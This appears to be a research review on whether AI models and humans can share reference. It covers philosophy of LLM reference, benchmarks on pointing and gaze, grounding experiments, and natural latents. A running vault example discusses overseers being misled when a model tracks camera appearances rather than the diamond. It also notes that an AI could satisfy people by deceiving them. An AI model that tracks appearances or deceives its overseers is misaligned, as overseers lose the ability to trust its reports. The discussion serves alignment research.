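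That is true only of the vector the model starts with, not of those it computes later. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT, an earlier language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses once the model had processed the context. A model can therefore register which sense is being used. This does not show that it intends that sense, so the main objection remains.

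Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) argues that models' words refer even if models have no intentions. People rarely have any particular intention about a name each time they use it, so Koch concludes that a name, once learned, keeps its referent unless the speaker means to change it. A person needs an intention only when first learning the name, to ensure that the new use continues the old one. Koch argues that a model's design serves this purpose instead, because developers build models to use words as the training texts use them.

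This is plausible for a model that has learned only from text, but less so after further training or instructions. A chatbot can call an aardvark "Napoleon" for the rest of a conversation if a user asks it to. Further training might also change a word's referent unintentionally, as happened with "Madagascar". Suppose developers train the vault's model to answer questions about the diamond, and reward answers that look right to people watching the camera feed. The information behind the model's use of "diamond" might then come mostly from the camera image. On Kripke's account, the word would still refer to diamonds, and some of the answers would be false. On Evans's account, which Koch thinks can also be adapted to models, the word might come to refer to the image.

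In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green doubts that models use words exactly as their training texts do. For example, a person can call a beach ball red because they see it, but a model without perception cannot. Green proposes a simpler argument, based on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act. This is the act of producing words as part of a language and in keeping with its grammar, with or without understanding them. Someone who says "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that it is a Swahili sentence with a noun and then a verb, has still used the Swahili word for dogs. Because models handle grammar well, Green concludes that all their words have their usual meanings.

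Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that phatic acts require intentions too, since a cough that sounds like "go" is not the word "go". Grammar also cannot connect a name to its bearer. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and somebody happens to have that name, Koch has not referred to that person. Green could answer that an invented sound does not count as that person's name just because it matches. But then something other than grammar must make a sound a particular name, and the obvious candidate is its history of use, which Koch's argument relies on.

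### Which words have a history to inherit?

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept a limited version of Mandelkern and Linzen's claim, because if "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano referred to nobody, readers could not call the biography's mistakes false. But they think the argument covers only names and similar terms. "Democracy" does not trace back to an object that somebody once named, and "here" depends on the speaker's location, which is unclear for a model. They also reject the argument's picture of language, and hold that people understand each other because the languages in their individual minds overlap.

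Koch's first paper answers part of this objection. Someone can introduce "gold" as a word for whatever is the same substance as certain samples, and later speakers can borrow it as they borrow a name. Koch argues that this also works for social kinds such as money, but it does not work for "here" or "us".

The overseer's question, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", needs both kinds of reference. "Diamond" names a kind, and the word has a long history and experts who can test whether a stone is one. But "the diamond" refers to one particular stone, which may not appear in any training text, so the context has to determine which stone it is. Koch allows that a model can pick up a name's referent from a user during a chat, so the overseer's own words might provide the link. That works only if the model continues the overseer's use of the words rather than applying them to whatever diamond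 shape the camera shows.

### From the word to the inside of the model

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, agrees that words can carry reference into a model but thinks this leaves much unexplained. A history of use connects "Paris" with the French capital, but it does not explain how a model treats Paris, France, differently from Paris, Texas, or why it places the Louvre in the first. Rhee's answer is a "referential profile", an organised set of descriptions, inferences, contrasts and corrections that lets different speakers refer to the same thing. People build such profiles partly from perception and memory, but models have to build theirs from the traces human practice leaves in language. Training turns these traces into numerical patterns spread across the model.

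Rhee's account helps to explain how a model can stay on one topic and distinguish it from similar ones, though Rhee does not claim that models understand these words or refer as people do. But a model with a good profile of diamonds could know that they are carbon and that thieves sometimes leave replicas, and still answer the overseer's question about the stone in the vault from the picture alone.

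Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look more closely at the model's internal states in "The Vector Grounding Problem" (first circulated in 2023, new version published in 2026). As Rhee explains, they distinguish referential grounding, which connects an internal state to something in the world, from other kinds of grounding, such as connections between words or between words and the senses. They hold that referential grounding requires more than connections between words, but not direct contact with the world. The state must carry information about the thing through suitable causal relations, and it must have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information.

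The second condition could make a difference in the vault. While the camera works properly, a state that tracks the stone and a state that tracks its picture carry the same information. Philosophers have long argued about a similar case, in which a frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves. The frog's ancestors fed on flies, but it is unclear whether the brain state behind the snap represents flies or small dark things. If people reward the model for answers that match the picture, this selection history favours tracking the picture at least as much as tracking the stone.

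### The word and the variable behind the answer

Another example from Friedl and colleagues shows how a word's referent can differ from what produces an answer. A model answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. One day the station's wind gauge jams, and from then on it always shows "no wind". A capable model that learns of the fault will estimate the wind from other evidence, while a second model might just repeat the gauge's reading. The two models may have given the same answers before the gauge jammed. If their words inherit their referents, "wind" still refers to wind in both models' answers afterward. On a windy day, the second model's "no wind" is then a false statement about the weather rather than a true one about the gauge.

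Inherited reference gives the overseer a standard for judging the model's answers. If "diamond" refers to diamonds, the answer "yes" is false when a replica is on the pedestal, whatever went on inside the model. But the model's use of the word does not show that the internal variable driving the answer tracks diamonds.

The argument for inherited reference cannot fill this gap, because it depends on a word being able to refer to one thing while the speaker's information is about another. Luke can refer to Peano while his information is really about Gödel's achievement. Mandelkern and Linzen use this to show that a model's words could refer even if the model has few or no true beliefs about their referents. For the same reason, we cannot tell from a word's referring to diamonds whether the model's information comes from diamonds.

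With people, we usually have evidence beyond a shared word that an answer depends on the thing it describes. When a jeweller says that a diamond is real, we know roughly how jewellers examine stones, and another jeweller can check. Without such evidence, an overseer cannot rely on a model's answer to depend on the diamond, even if both use a word that refers to diamonds.

### Things that have no name yet

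Inheritance also cannot help with a feature that no human has named, because there is no word to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine whether models can refer to things by names of their own. They start from the idea that a model only passes on meaning that people created, as a photocopier does. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a copier by accident, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They argue that this idea can explain how even a model's new sentences have meaning, because the model takes its words from human texts and combines them in ways that depend on those texts being intelligible.

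New names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts. GPT-4 wrote that "Marion Starlight" played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre, although no training text uses it for him. They also propose having a model draw a picture out of typed characters, then name and describe its parts, which would not have existed before the model drew them.

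Human intentions might still explain how such names refer. Lederman and Mahowald consider the intentions of the people who give feedback in training, the developers, the user and the reader, and find a problem with each. They think the reader's intentions are the most promising, but object with the example of a frog that croaks something like "rain" only on nights before it rains. A listener could learn about the weather from the frog, but the croak would not be a word.

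The new names would be easy to explain if models had intentions of their own. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and intentions whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald think models may meet this standard, which does not require consciousness. If the standard is right, one premise of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument fails. They would presumably reply that explaining behaviour well is not enough, and the two sides have no agreed way to settle this.

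The example of Marion Starlight also shows how little a coined name may reveal. Much of the description fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. Readers can narrow down who is meant only because they have other sources on the Revolution. With the picture, they could look at the parts.

Humans have no such help with a feature they can neither perceive nor find in their books. A model could still introduce a name for it by description, as Koch allows. If the description used only words that humans and the model already shared, and exactly one thing fitted it, people could use the name to ask further questions. But without an independent way to detect the feature, they could not tell from the name whether it referred to anything, just as astronomers who discussed Vulcan in the 1860s could not tell from its name that it did not exist.

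## Do current AI models follow human pointing, gaze and demonstratives?

When a diamond is in view, a speaker can show which one they mean by pointing at it, looking at it or saying "that one", and another person will usually understand. Shared reference should be easiest in such cases, because both parties can see the object. Several research groups have tested whether AI models understand too, mostly with photographs and short videos.

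### Choosing between "this one" and "that one"

*You Prefer This One, I Prefer Yours* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared people with seven multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Each picture showed a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table with four objects on it. One child was speaking, and the participant chose which of four options that child should say.

In the vocabulary task the objects differed, so the participant needed only the right noun. In the possessive task each child had a pair of objects at their end of the table, and the options combined "I prefer" or "You prefer" with "mine" or "yours". In the demonstrative task all four objects were identical, and the options ended in "this one" or "that one". A separate group of 120 people did each task, and each model did 768 trials per task.

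| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Possessives | 93% | 88% (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Demonstratives | 83% | 69% (GPT-4o) |

Random guessing would have scored 25 percent. The three strongest models caught up with people on possessives when the prompt told them to consider who was speaking, who had the preference and who owned the object. A similar prompt about distance raised GPT-4o's score on demonstratives only to 74 percent, which was not a reliable improvement.

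The human participants had to follow a line showing where a child was looking, but the models didn't, because a green square marked the object and the text named the child who was looking. The models' scores therefore measure how well they chose words, not whether they could follow a gaze. The scoring was also based only on distance. Speakers also consider the listener's attention, so some of the human "errors" may have been ordinary uses of "this" and "that".

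### Following a finger

Understanding "this" when someone points is a different skill. For *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 10,567 questions about simulated rooms, where software checked that a straight line from the fingertip reached the target. They added 1,162 examples that eight volunteers recorded with smart glasses in shops, streets and homes. Some questions described the gesture ("the object I am pointing at"), while others just used "this".

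On a test set drawn from both sources, people answered 95.9 percent of the questions correctly. The best commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 62.7 percent correctly, and guessing would have given 30.2 percent. The models often picked something near the hand or something eye-catching instead of following the line of the finger. In a video example from *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and another model said that two pots differed in colour when both were black.

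A model that picks whatever is near the hand does well when people point at nearby things. A person who tried a few such cases would conclude that the model understood pointing, and would discover the mistake only when pointing at something across the room.

Training can correct much of this. Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, only on the simulated examples, and its score on the real ones rose from 58 to 72 percent. The model could evidently learn to follow pointing, and its earlier training had probably included too few examples from the pointer's own viewpoint.

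### Following the eyes

For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) took 1,360 photographs of a man at a table looking at one of two, three or four objects. Sometimes his head faced the object he was looking at, and sometimes it faced another one. People were substantially better at identifying the object he was looking at than the models, which included GPT-5.2 and were told to answer without writing out any reasoning.

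The models relied mostly on the direction of the man's head and neglected his eyes. Zhang and colleagues ruled out low image resolution and trouble naming the objects as explanations. They suspect the training data is the cause, since a different vision model improved after training on suitable examples. In everyday scenes, people usually turn their heads towards what they look at, so a model that follows heads will do better there than in this experiment.

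*Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) measured gaze-following in more varied pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro misjudged the direction of a person's gaze by 16.4 degrees on average, and GPT-5.4 Thinking by 22.4 degrees. A specialised gaze model was off by 11.0 degrees, about the same as a human judge. The general models came closer to the specialised one at judging whether two people were looking at each other. The better of them scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect, and the specialised model scored 0.90. At judging whether two people were attending to the same thing, they scored 0.73 and 0.82.

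To take part in joint attention, rather than just recognise it between two other people, a model would also need its partner to be able to tell what it was attending to. A chatbot has no eyes to follow, and even a robot's gaze did not lead one-year-olds to expect an object. A model can still direct a person's attention in other ways, such as by drawing a box on a picture. Developers are also building general models for following gaze, such as *LookAnything* (2026), which locates what a person is looking at and describes it.

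### How much newer models have improved

The developers of the models in these experiments have since released stronger ones. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, including some about drawn arrows and pointing hands. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 percent correctly on a single try. Individual people working without tools answered 90.8 percent of a subset correctly.

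Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure. They grouped similar questions in fours, and a model passed a group only if it answered every question correctly four times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90.2 percent of the groups that tested vision, Gemini 4 Carbon 69.9 percent, and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro 21.1 percent. This comparison exaggerates the progress somewhat, because they kept only questions that at least one of several older models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, had failed. Even so, the low scores from 2025 and early 2026 are no longer a good guide to how well the best models follow a visible arrow or finger.

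Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across the 18 models, though GPT-6.2 Astra answered wrongly only about 2 percent of the time. The largest single cause, at 31 percent, was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image. Letting the models reason for longer raised their strict scores by almost 30 percentage points on logical deduction but by only 2 on arrows and pointing. If a model misreads where an arrow leads, its further reasoning will usually rely on the same misreading.

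Models do much worse when they have to infer something the picture does not show. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested what people can tell at a glance, such as why a man has stopped running after a bus. People answered 93.1 percent of the questions correctly, while GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 53.6 percent correctly. On questions about people's intentions, beliefs and social roles, the model scored 46.1 percent and people scored 89.1 percent. Pointing often depends on this kind of inference. For example, a model could correctly identify the empty shelf a shopper is pointing at and still not realise that the shopper wants bread.

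### Seeing the same scene differently

Two people looking at a photograph get roughly the same information from it, but a model gets the output of an image encoder. The encoder typically shrinks the picture, which removes fine detail, then cuts it into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each square that also reflects the squares around it. Encoders can also lose distinctions that their training didn't require. Many were trained to match pictures to captions, which seldom mention which way something is facing. In 2024 Shengbang Tong and colleagues found pairs of pictures that people could easily tell apart but that a widely used encoder of this type represented almost identically, including some that differed in the direction an animal or object faced.

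Models can also miss a glance or a quick gesture in a video if it falls between the still frames they receive. Guo and colleagues gave some models at most 500 frames from each clip.

Models also pick up patterns that people do not see. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that an image classifier labelled, for example, a dog as a cat. They then trained a new classifier only on the altered photographs, using the first classifier's answers as labels. Nearly all these labels looked wrong to people. Yet the new classifier recognised cats in unaltered photographs far more often than chance, so the patterns people could not see must have carried real information about cats.

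In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained a model that could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors did not know how to do. If such a model pointed to the relevant part of the photograph, a doctor could look at it and still not see what the model was responding to, so the two would not have a shared referent.

Some models receive data from sensors that detect things people can't. For example, satellites record near-infrared light, which healthy plants reflect strongly. Software can display this light as red, and people learn to read these pictures. But some instruments record hundreds of bands of light, and a colour picture can show only three at once. A model that uses all the bands may detect a diseased patch in a field that looks uniform in every picture the farmer has tried.

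A model that receives only text cannot see what a user is pointing or looking at. A transcript of "Put that over there" leaves out the pointing, so the user has to write something like "the blue jug" and "beside the sink" instead. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, notes that text is only one part of how people communicate, and that people learn what "red" means from experience with red things. Users may also fail to notice that a model cannot see something. When Guo and colleagues withheld the pictures from GPT-6 Astra, it answered 6.6 percent of the questions correctly, and on questions with two possible answers it tended to choose one and invent details to support it.

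People do not always judge distances better than AI models do. *FlowBench* (2026) included questions about whether objects were within a certain distance of each other. GPT-6 Astra answered 85.6 percent of them correctly and people 71.3 percent, although they did not all answer the same questions. When a person and a model disagree about which jug is "near the door", the person may have misjudged the distance.

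Checking one model's view of a scene by asking another model gives an overseer less protection than it seems to, because models tend to fail on the same questions. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic visual abilities, eight models each tried 2,876 items three times, and 16 percent of the items were never solved by any model. Guo and colleagues found that when five or more models failed a question, most of them usually failed for the same reason.

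### How conversation partners settle on a name

People often refer to things that have no ready name, and they manage it by working together. Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs showed how in a well-known experiment published in 1986. Two people sat on either side of a screen with the same 12 abstract figures. One of them, the director, described the figures in a certain order, and the other, the matcher, tried to arrange them in that order. They did this six times, and each figure went through roughly the same steps:

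1. The director proposed a description, for example that the figure looked like someone ice skating with both arms out in front.
2. The matcher accepted it, asked for more, or suggested another way of seeing the figure.
3. If the matcher had not accepted it, either of them repaired, expanded or replaced the description.
4. Both made clear that they now understood it well enough to go on.
5. In later rounds they reused the agreed description in a shorter form, such as "the ice skater".

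Directors used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the last. Psychologists call this process grounding. The partners look for evidence that they understand each other and stop when they have enough for their purpose. The short name at the end is good evidence of understanding, because it works only if the matcher remembers what they agreed.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, repeated the experiment online, using photographs of 12 baskets and typed messages over four rounds. The matcher also had four extra baskets to rule out. Each of the 89 pairs consisted of two people, two copies of GPT-5.2, or one of each.

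Human pairs placed about 80 percent of the baskets correctly in the first round and over 90 percent in the last, using fewer and fewer words. One pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent". Pairs of models started better, at 92 percent, but fell to 77 percent. When a model directed a person, accuracy started at about 85 percent and fell by about 15 points per round. When a person directed a model, accuracy was lowest in the first round and did not improve, even though these pairs exchanged the most words.

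The models proposed long descriptions but were poor at the later steps. As matchers, they confirmed almost everything, often by repeating the whole description, whether or not there was any doubt. Repeating a description shows only that the matcher received it, and the models sometimes went on to place the wrong basket. As directors, they did not shorten descriptions that had worked, and sometimes added new details, which could make a human partner wonder whether the description now referred to a different basket. Many of the people who worked with a model as director soon stopped asking questions and just typed "got it".

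Zeng and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning to make it reply quickly, which may explain the falling accuracy. When they switched it on for pairs of models, accuracy stayed between 83 and 100 percent. They saw no steady improvement and concluded that the models were still not building common ground. But they ran each setting only once or twice, and a pair that already places 11 of 12 baskets correctly has little room to improve. The models' wordiness is stronger evidence for their conclusion, because it persisted with reasoning on.

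Models can learn to form short names for things during a conversation. Zeng and colleagues describe work by Yilun Hua and others, who trained models to do this and cut the length of their messages by up to 26 percent. Ordinary training may do little to encourage this, since most of a model's conversations are with strangers and do not return to the same objects.

### Agents that agree on signs without seeing alike

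Grounding between people relies on similar eyes and a shared language. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, studied how two agents could arrive at common signs without either. In their mathematical model, agents A and B attend to the same object, but each receives its own observation and forms its own internal state, z_A or z_B. Neither can inspect the other's state. Because one object lies behind both states, they are statistically related, and the strength of the relation is

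V = log [ p(z_A, z_B) / ( p(z_A) p(z_B) ) ].

The numerator is the probability of the two states if both agents are attending to the same object, and the denominator is their probability if the agents are attending to separate objects. V is positive when a single object explains the states better. If the objects fall into categories, the category can explain much of the relation, so a word for the category is worth sharing.

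The agents find such words by playing a naming game. Suppose B currently uses the word w for an object and A proposes w′. B accepts the new word with probability

min( 1, p(z_B | w′) / p(z_B | w) ).

B always accepts the proposed word if it fits B's own state at least as well as the current word does. Otherwise, the worse the proposed word fits, the less likely B is to accept it. B doesn't need to know anything about what A perceives.

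In one simulation, each agent saw a different, noisy, flattened view of 256 objects in four clusters. Over 16 runs, the agents' words matched the true clusters better on average than when the listener accepted every proposal or when the agents did not communicate. In another simulation, two agents saw pictures of ten scanned objects, such as an apple, from different angles. They agreed on words more often, and sorted the objects more accurately, when the listener could refuse a word. Agents with different views can develop a shared vocabulary if each checks the other's words against its own evidence.

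Taniguchi and colleagues assume a shared object and a finite set of categories, and they do not try to explain how the agents become aware that they are attending to the same thing. An overseer and a model cannot rely on either assumption when a feature is hidden, because the overseer may not be observing the feature and may have no category for it.

Suppose A can tell a diamond from a replica and B cannot. B's state is then equally probable whichever word is right, so the fraction in the acceptance rule equals 1 and B accepts whatever A proposes. They would always agree on a word, but B's agreement would be no evidence that A had used the right one.

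## Do humans and AI models represent the same features of the world?

When an overseer asks a model about the diamond, the model may contain nothing that corresponds to the diamond. It may divide the world into quite different things and still predict the camera's footage very well. A mind's ontology is the set of things and variables it uses to model the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when two minds use different ontologies, and it threatens the condition of common categories.

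### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020) argued in *The Pointers Problem* that people's values depend mostly on latent variables in their own models of the world. People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from the light and sound that reach them. They also care about how these things really are, not only about their own estimates. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even though they will never find out.

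An AI that uses people's reactions to learn what they want can therefore learn the wrong thing. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures do not show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. If the person gives a low rank to a world whose news reports show mass graves, the AI may conclude that people object only to killings that reach the news.

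To avoid this mistake, the AI would have to aim at the variables people care about, so it would need to know what those variables correspond to in the world or in its own model. Wentworth called this the pointers problem. Some variables have no counterpart. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, but an accurate model of the world has no variable for ghosts. The AI could use the person's model instead, but it would then predict badly. A counterpart seems more likely for trees. Wentworth suggests that even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern that trees share, because examining one tree gives information about others.

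A single mind can face a similar problem when it changes its ontology. Peter de Blanc called this an "ontological crisis" in 2011. Suppose a system's goal is to protect diamonds, which it defines as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. If it then adopts a better theory with only protons, neutrons and electrons, it has to work out what its goal now refers to. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, describes the task as connecting goals to a changing ontology without changing their effect.

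The thesis argues that this is several related problems. Some arise when the level of detail changes. An atom reduces fairly simply to its particles, but many different mechanisms can count as a lock, and some pairs of descriptions may have no common measure. Others come from context, including social context. For example, whether a piece of paper is money depends on what people will accept as payment.

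### Helping with something the helper does not represent

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) separates ontology mismatch from related problems, such as the difficulty of inferring people's values from their behaviour. Even an AI that knew exactly what people believed and valued might not know how to act on that knowledge, because people's values could be about variables that the AI's own model lacks.

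Demski gives the example of depression, which people talk about as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms. Many psychologists think it is instead a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. Suppose an AI represents every symptom and every link between them but has no variable for depression. People want to eliminate depression but cannot follow a model that detailed. If the AI adopts the human model, it gives up its better understanding. If it instead aims to convince people that depression is cured, it may succeed without helping anyone.

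Wentworth looks for the most faithful translation between the two ontologies. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that the system should then recognise this rather than use the best one available. He proposes that people judge by their own standards whether the AI's estimates track what they care about. A patient, for example, may trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are over their own, even if the psychiatrist thinks of depression quite differently. The estimates have to track the condition and not the patient's opinion of it, because an AI could match people's opinions by deceiving them.

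This allows humans and AI models to refer to the same feature without having similar concepts, much as Lingens could understand Lauben's warning. But the patient can cite the psychiatrist's training and successful treatments as evidence, and the overseer would need comparable evidence that the model's answers depend on the diamond's actual state.

### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out mathematically when one agent can be certain that a translation exists. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same world. Both models cover two observations, X₁ and X₂, which could be readings taken at different places or times. The agents agree on how probable every combination of readings is:

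P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model).

Each agent also has a latent variable, Λ, that explains all the dependence between the two observations, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is fixed. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. Alice and Bob can both satisfy it with very different latent variables, consistent with Quine's point that agreement about observations does not settle what explains them.

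Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whichever one he uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent variable also meets a second condition, redundancy. This requires that either observation alone is enough to recover it, so there must be functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates this with two drawings. One artist draws random green and purple lines, then sends a copy of only the green ones to a second artist, who adds new purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent because anyone can read them off either drawing and they explain everything the two drawings have in common. The first artist's complete drawing also explains what the two have in common, but it is not a natural latent because nobody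 could recover its purple lines from the second drawing.

The proof depends on the result that any mediating latent variable determines any redundant one. Call the mediating variable M and the redundant one R. When M is held at one value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal R, so they always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies. If each could be 0 or 1, for instance, they would sometimes differ. R therefore has only one possible value for each value of M, so M determines R.

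A natural latent is therefore sufficient for the guarantee. Alice's natural latent is redundant and Bob's latent variable mediates, so Bob's latent variable determines Alice's.

A natural latent is also necessary for Alice to be sure of a translation from every latent variable Bob might use. Suppose she cannot recover her latent variable from X₁ alone. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ mediates trivially (once Bob knows its value, it can no longer vary with X₂). His latent variable would then not determine Alice's. The same argument works for X₂, so Alice must be able to recover her latent variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

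If Alice and Bob each use a natural latent over the same two observations, each latent determines the other, so the two differ only in how their values are labeled.

Most interesting natural latents meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version that allows for error. They measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

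The coin's bias mediates exactly, because someone who knows it learns nothing about the second batch from the first. The majority side in the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority unless the coin is nearly fair. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem limits the uncertainty about that majority, given the bias, to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knew only the coin's bias could therefore usually tell which side had come up more often in the first batch.

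### What the theorem guarantees in the vault

Suppose two sensors in the vault each report whether the diamond is present, and a thief can fool both with a single trick.

| State of the vault | First sensor | Second sensor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | "present" | "present" | 0.8 |
| The diamond is gone and the sensors work | "absent" | "absent" | 0.1 |
| The diamond is gone and the trick fools the sensors | "present" | "present" | 0.1 |

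The overseer and the model agree that there is a 0.9 probability of both sensors reading "present" and a 0.1 probability of both reading "absent". The shared reading is a natural latent because either sensor reveals it and it determines what both sensors read.

The true state of the vault, with its three possible values, also mediates, because each state fixes both readings. But it is not redundant. A reading of "absent" reveals the state, while "present" leaves a probability of 8/9 that the diamond is safe and 1/9 that it is gone. The average uncertainty about the state, given one sensor, is

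H(state | sensor) = 0.9 × [ (8/9) log₂(9/8) + (1/9) log₂ 9 ] ≈ 0.45 bits.

Checking the other sensor does not help, because the two sensors always agree. Using a simpler variable, whether the diamond is safe or gone, does not help either. It leaves the same 0.45 bits of uncertainty, and it does not mediate between the sensors, because they still vary together when the diamond is gone.

The theorem therefore guarantees a translation for the appearance but not for the diamond. Any latent variable that accounts for the two sensors determines what they read. But a model whose only latent variable is the common reading predicts the sensors just as well as a model that tracks the diamond, and the overseer could not work out from that reading where the diamond is.

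More sensors of the same kind would not change this, because the same trick would fool them. Suppose the overseer installs a heat probe that the trick does not affect. Diamond conducts heat much better than glass, so the probe can show whether there is a real diamond on the pedestal. If the probe is always accurate, anyone who reads it together with one sensor can tell all three states apart.

The model's latent variable may still not determine the state. Let X₁ be the first sensor and X₂ be the second sensor and the probe together. The model could use the first sensor's reading as its latent variable and treat the probe as partly random, so that when the sensor reads "present", the probe finds no diamond one time in nine. Such a model would predict every combination of readings with the right probability. Dividing the three instruments differently would not help, because only one of the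 two observations can include the probe.

A second independent trace of the diamond solves the problem. Suppose the overseer adds an instrument that measures how the stone bends light, and the trick does not affect this instrument either. Let X₁ be the first sensor and the heat probe, and let X₂ be the second sensor and the light instrument. Each observation now reveals the state of the vault by itself, so the state is a natural latent. The model can no longer treat the missing diamond as chance variation in one instrument, because the diamond's absence affects both observations. Any latent variable that explains why the two observations vary together has to determine whether the diamond is there.

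Real instruments make mistakes, but the guarantee weakens only gradually. Suppose the heat probe and the light instrument each give the wrong result 1 percent of the time, independently of each other. If X₁ consists only of the heat probe's result and X₂ only of the light instrument's, each leaves about 0.07 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. The uncertainty after translation is then at most about 0.14 bits, compared with 0.72 bits for someone with no evidence. But if a thief found a replica that fooled both instruments, the instruments' errors would no longer be independent and the original problem would return.

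### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell point out that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

A model that predicts better than the overseer also breaks the assumption that both parties agree about the observations. Suppose the model can tell from a planned sequence of actions that the sensors will almost certainly read "absent" tonight, while the overseer still gives this a probability of 0.1. Then the theorem does not apply to those readings. Wentworth and Lorell allow the agents to disagree about other things, so the overseer could look for simpler observations that both parties agree about. But the model is likely to predict better than people in the cases where people most need its help.

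A translation may be possible even without a guarantee. The guarantee has to cover every latent variable the model might use, including odd choices such as the raw reading of one sensor. An actual model uses particular variables, and Christiano and colleagues' argument about the tampered camera suggests that the diamond's location may be one of them.

Sam Eisenstat developed a related theory of how a mind organises many variables at once. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk whose clerks keep notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. For each visitor, a clerk fetches every notebook whose label matches one of the visitor's questions. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, so material used in several answers should go in its own notebook. Eisenstat proved that two people who organise the same information nearly as well as possible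 will have approximately equivalent notebooks, and so can translate between their concepts.

This theory also starts from something the parties already agree on, and *condensation and relevance* gives the readings of scientific instruments as an example. It requires both parties to organise information efficiently for answering the same questions. People want to know whether the diamond is safe, while the vault's predictor is trained only to predict what the camera will show. Whether people and the predictor would form the same concepts is therefore partly an empirical question.

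### Do AI models converge on one picture of the world?

Wentworth and Lorell expect many different minds to form natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that explains how two parts of the world are related, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to represent it. They also note that babies can learn a word from a few examples, which suggests that babies have identified most possible referents before they hear the word.

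In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that the internal representations of AI models become more alike as the models become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

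Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They then did the same for the captions with a language model, and measured how far the two sets of neighbours overlapped. If A(i) and B(i) are the two sets for item i, the score is

s = the average over all i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / 10.

More capable language models scored higher, although the overlap was small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one typical pair of models, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

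*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. Other researchers have questioned how much of the convergence is real.

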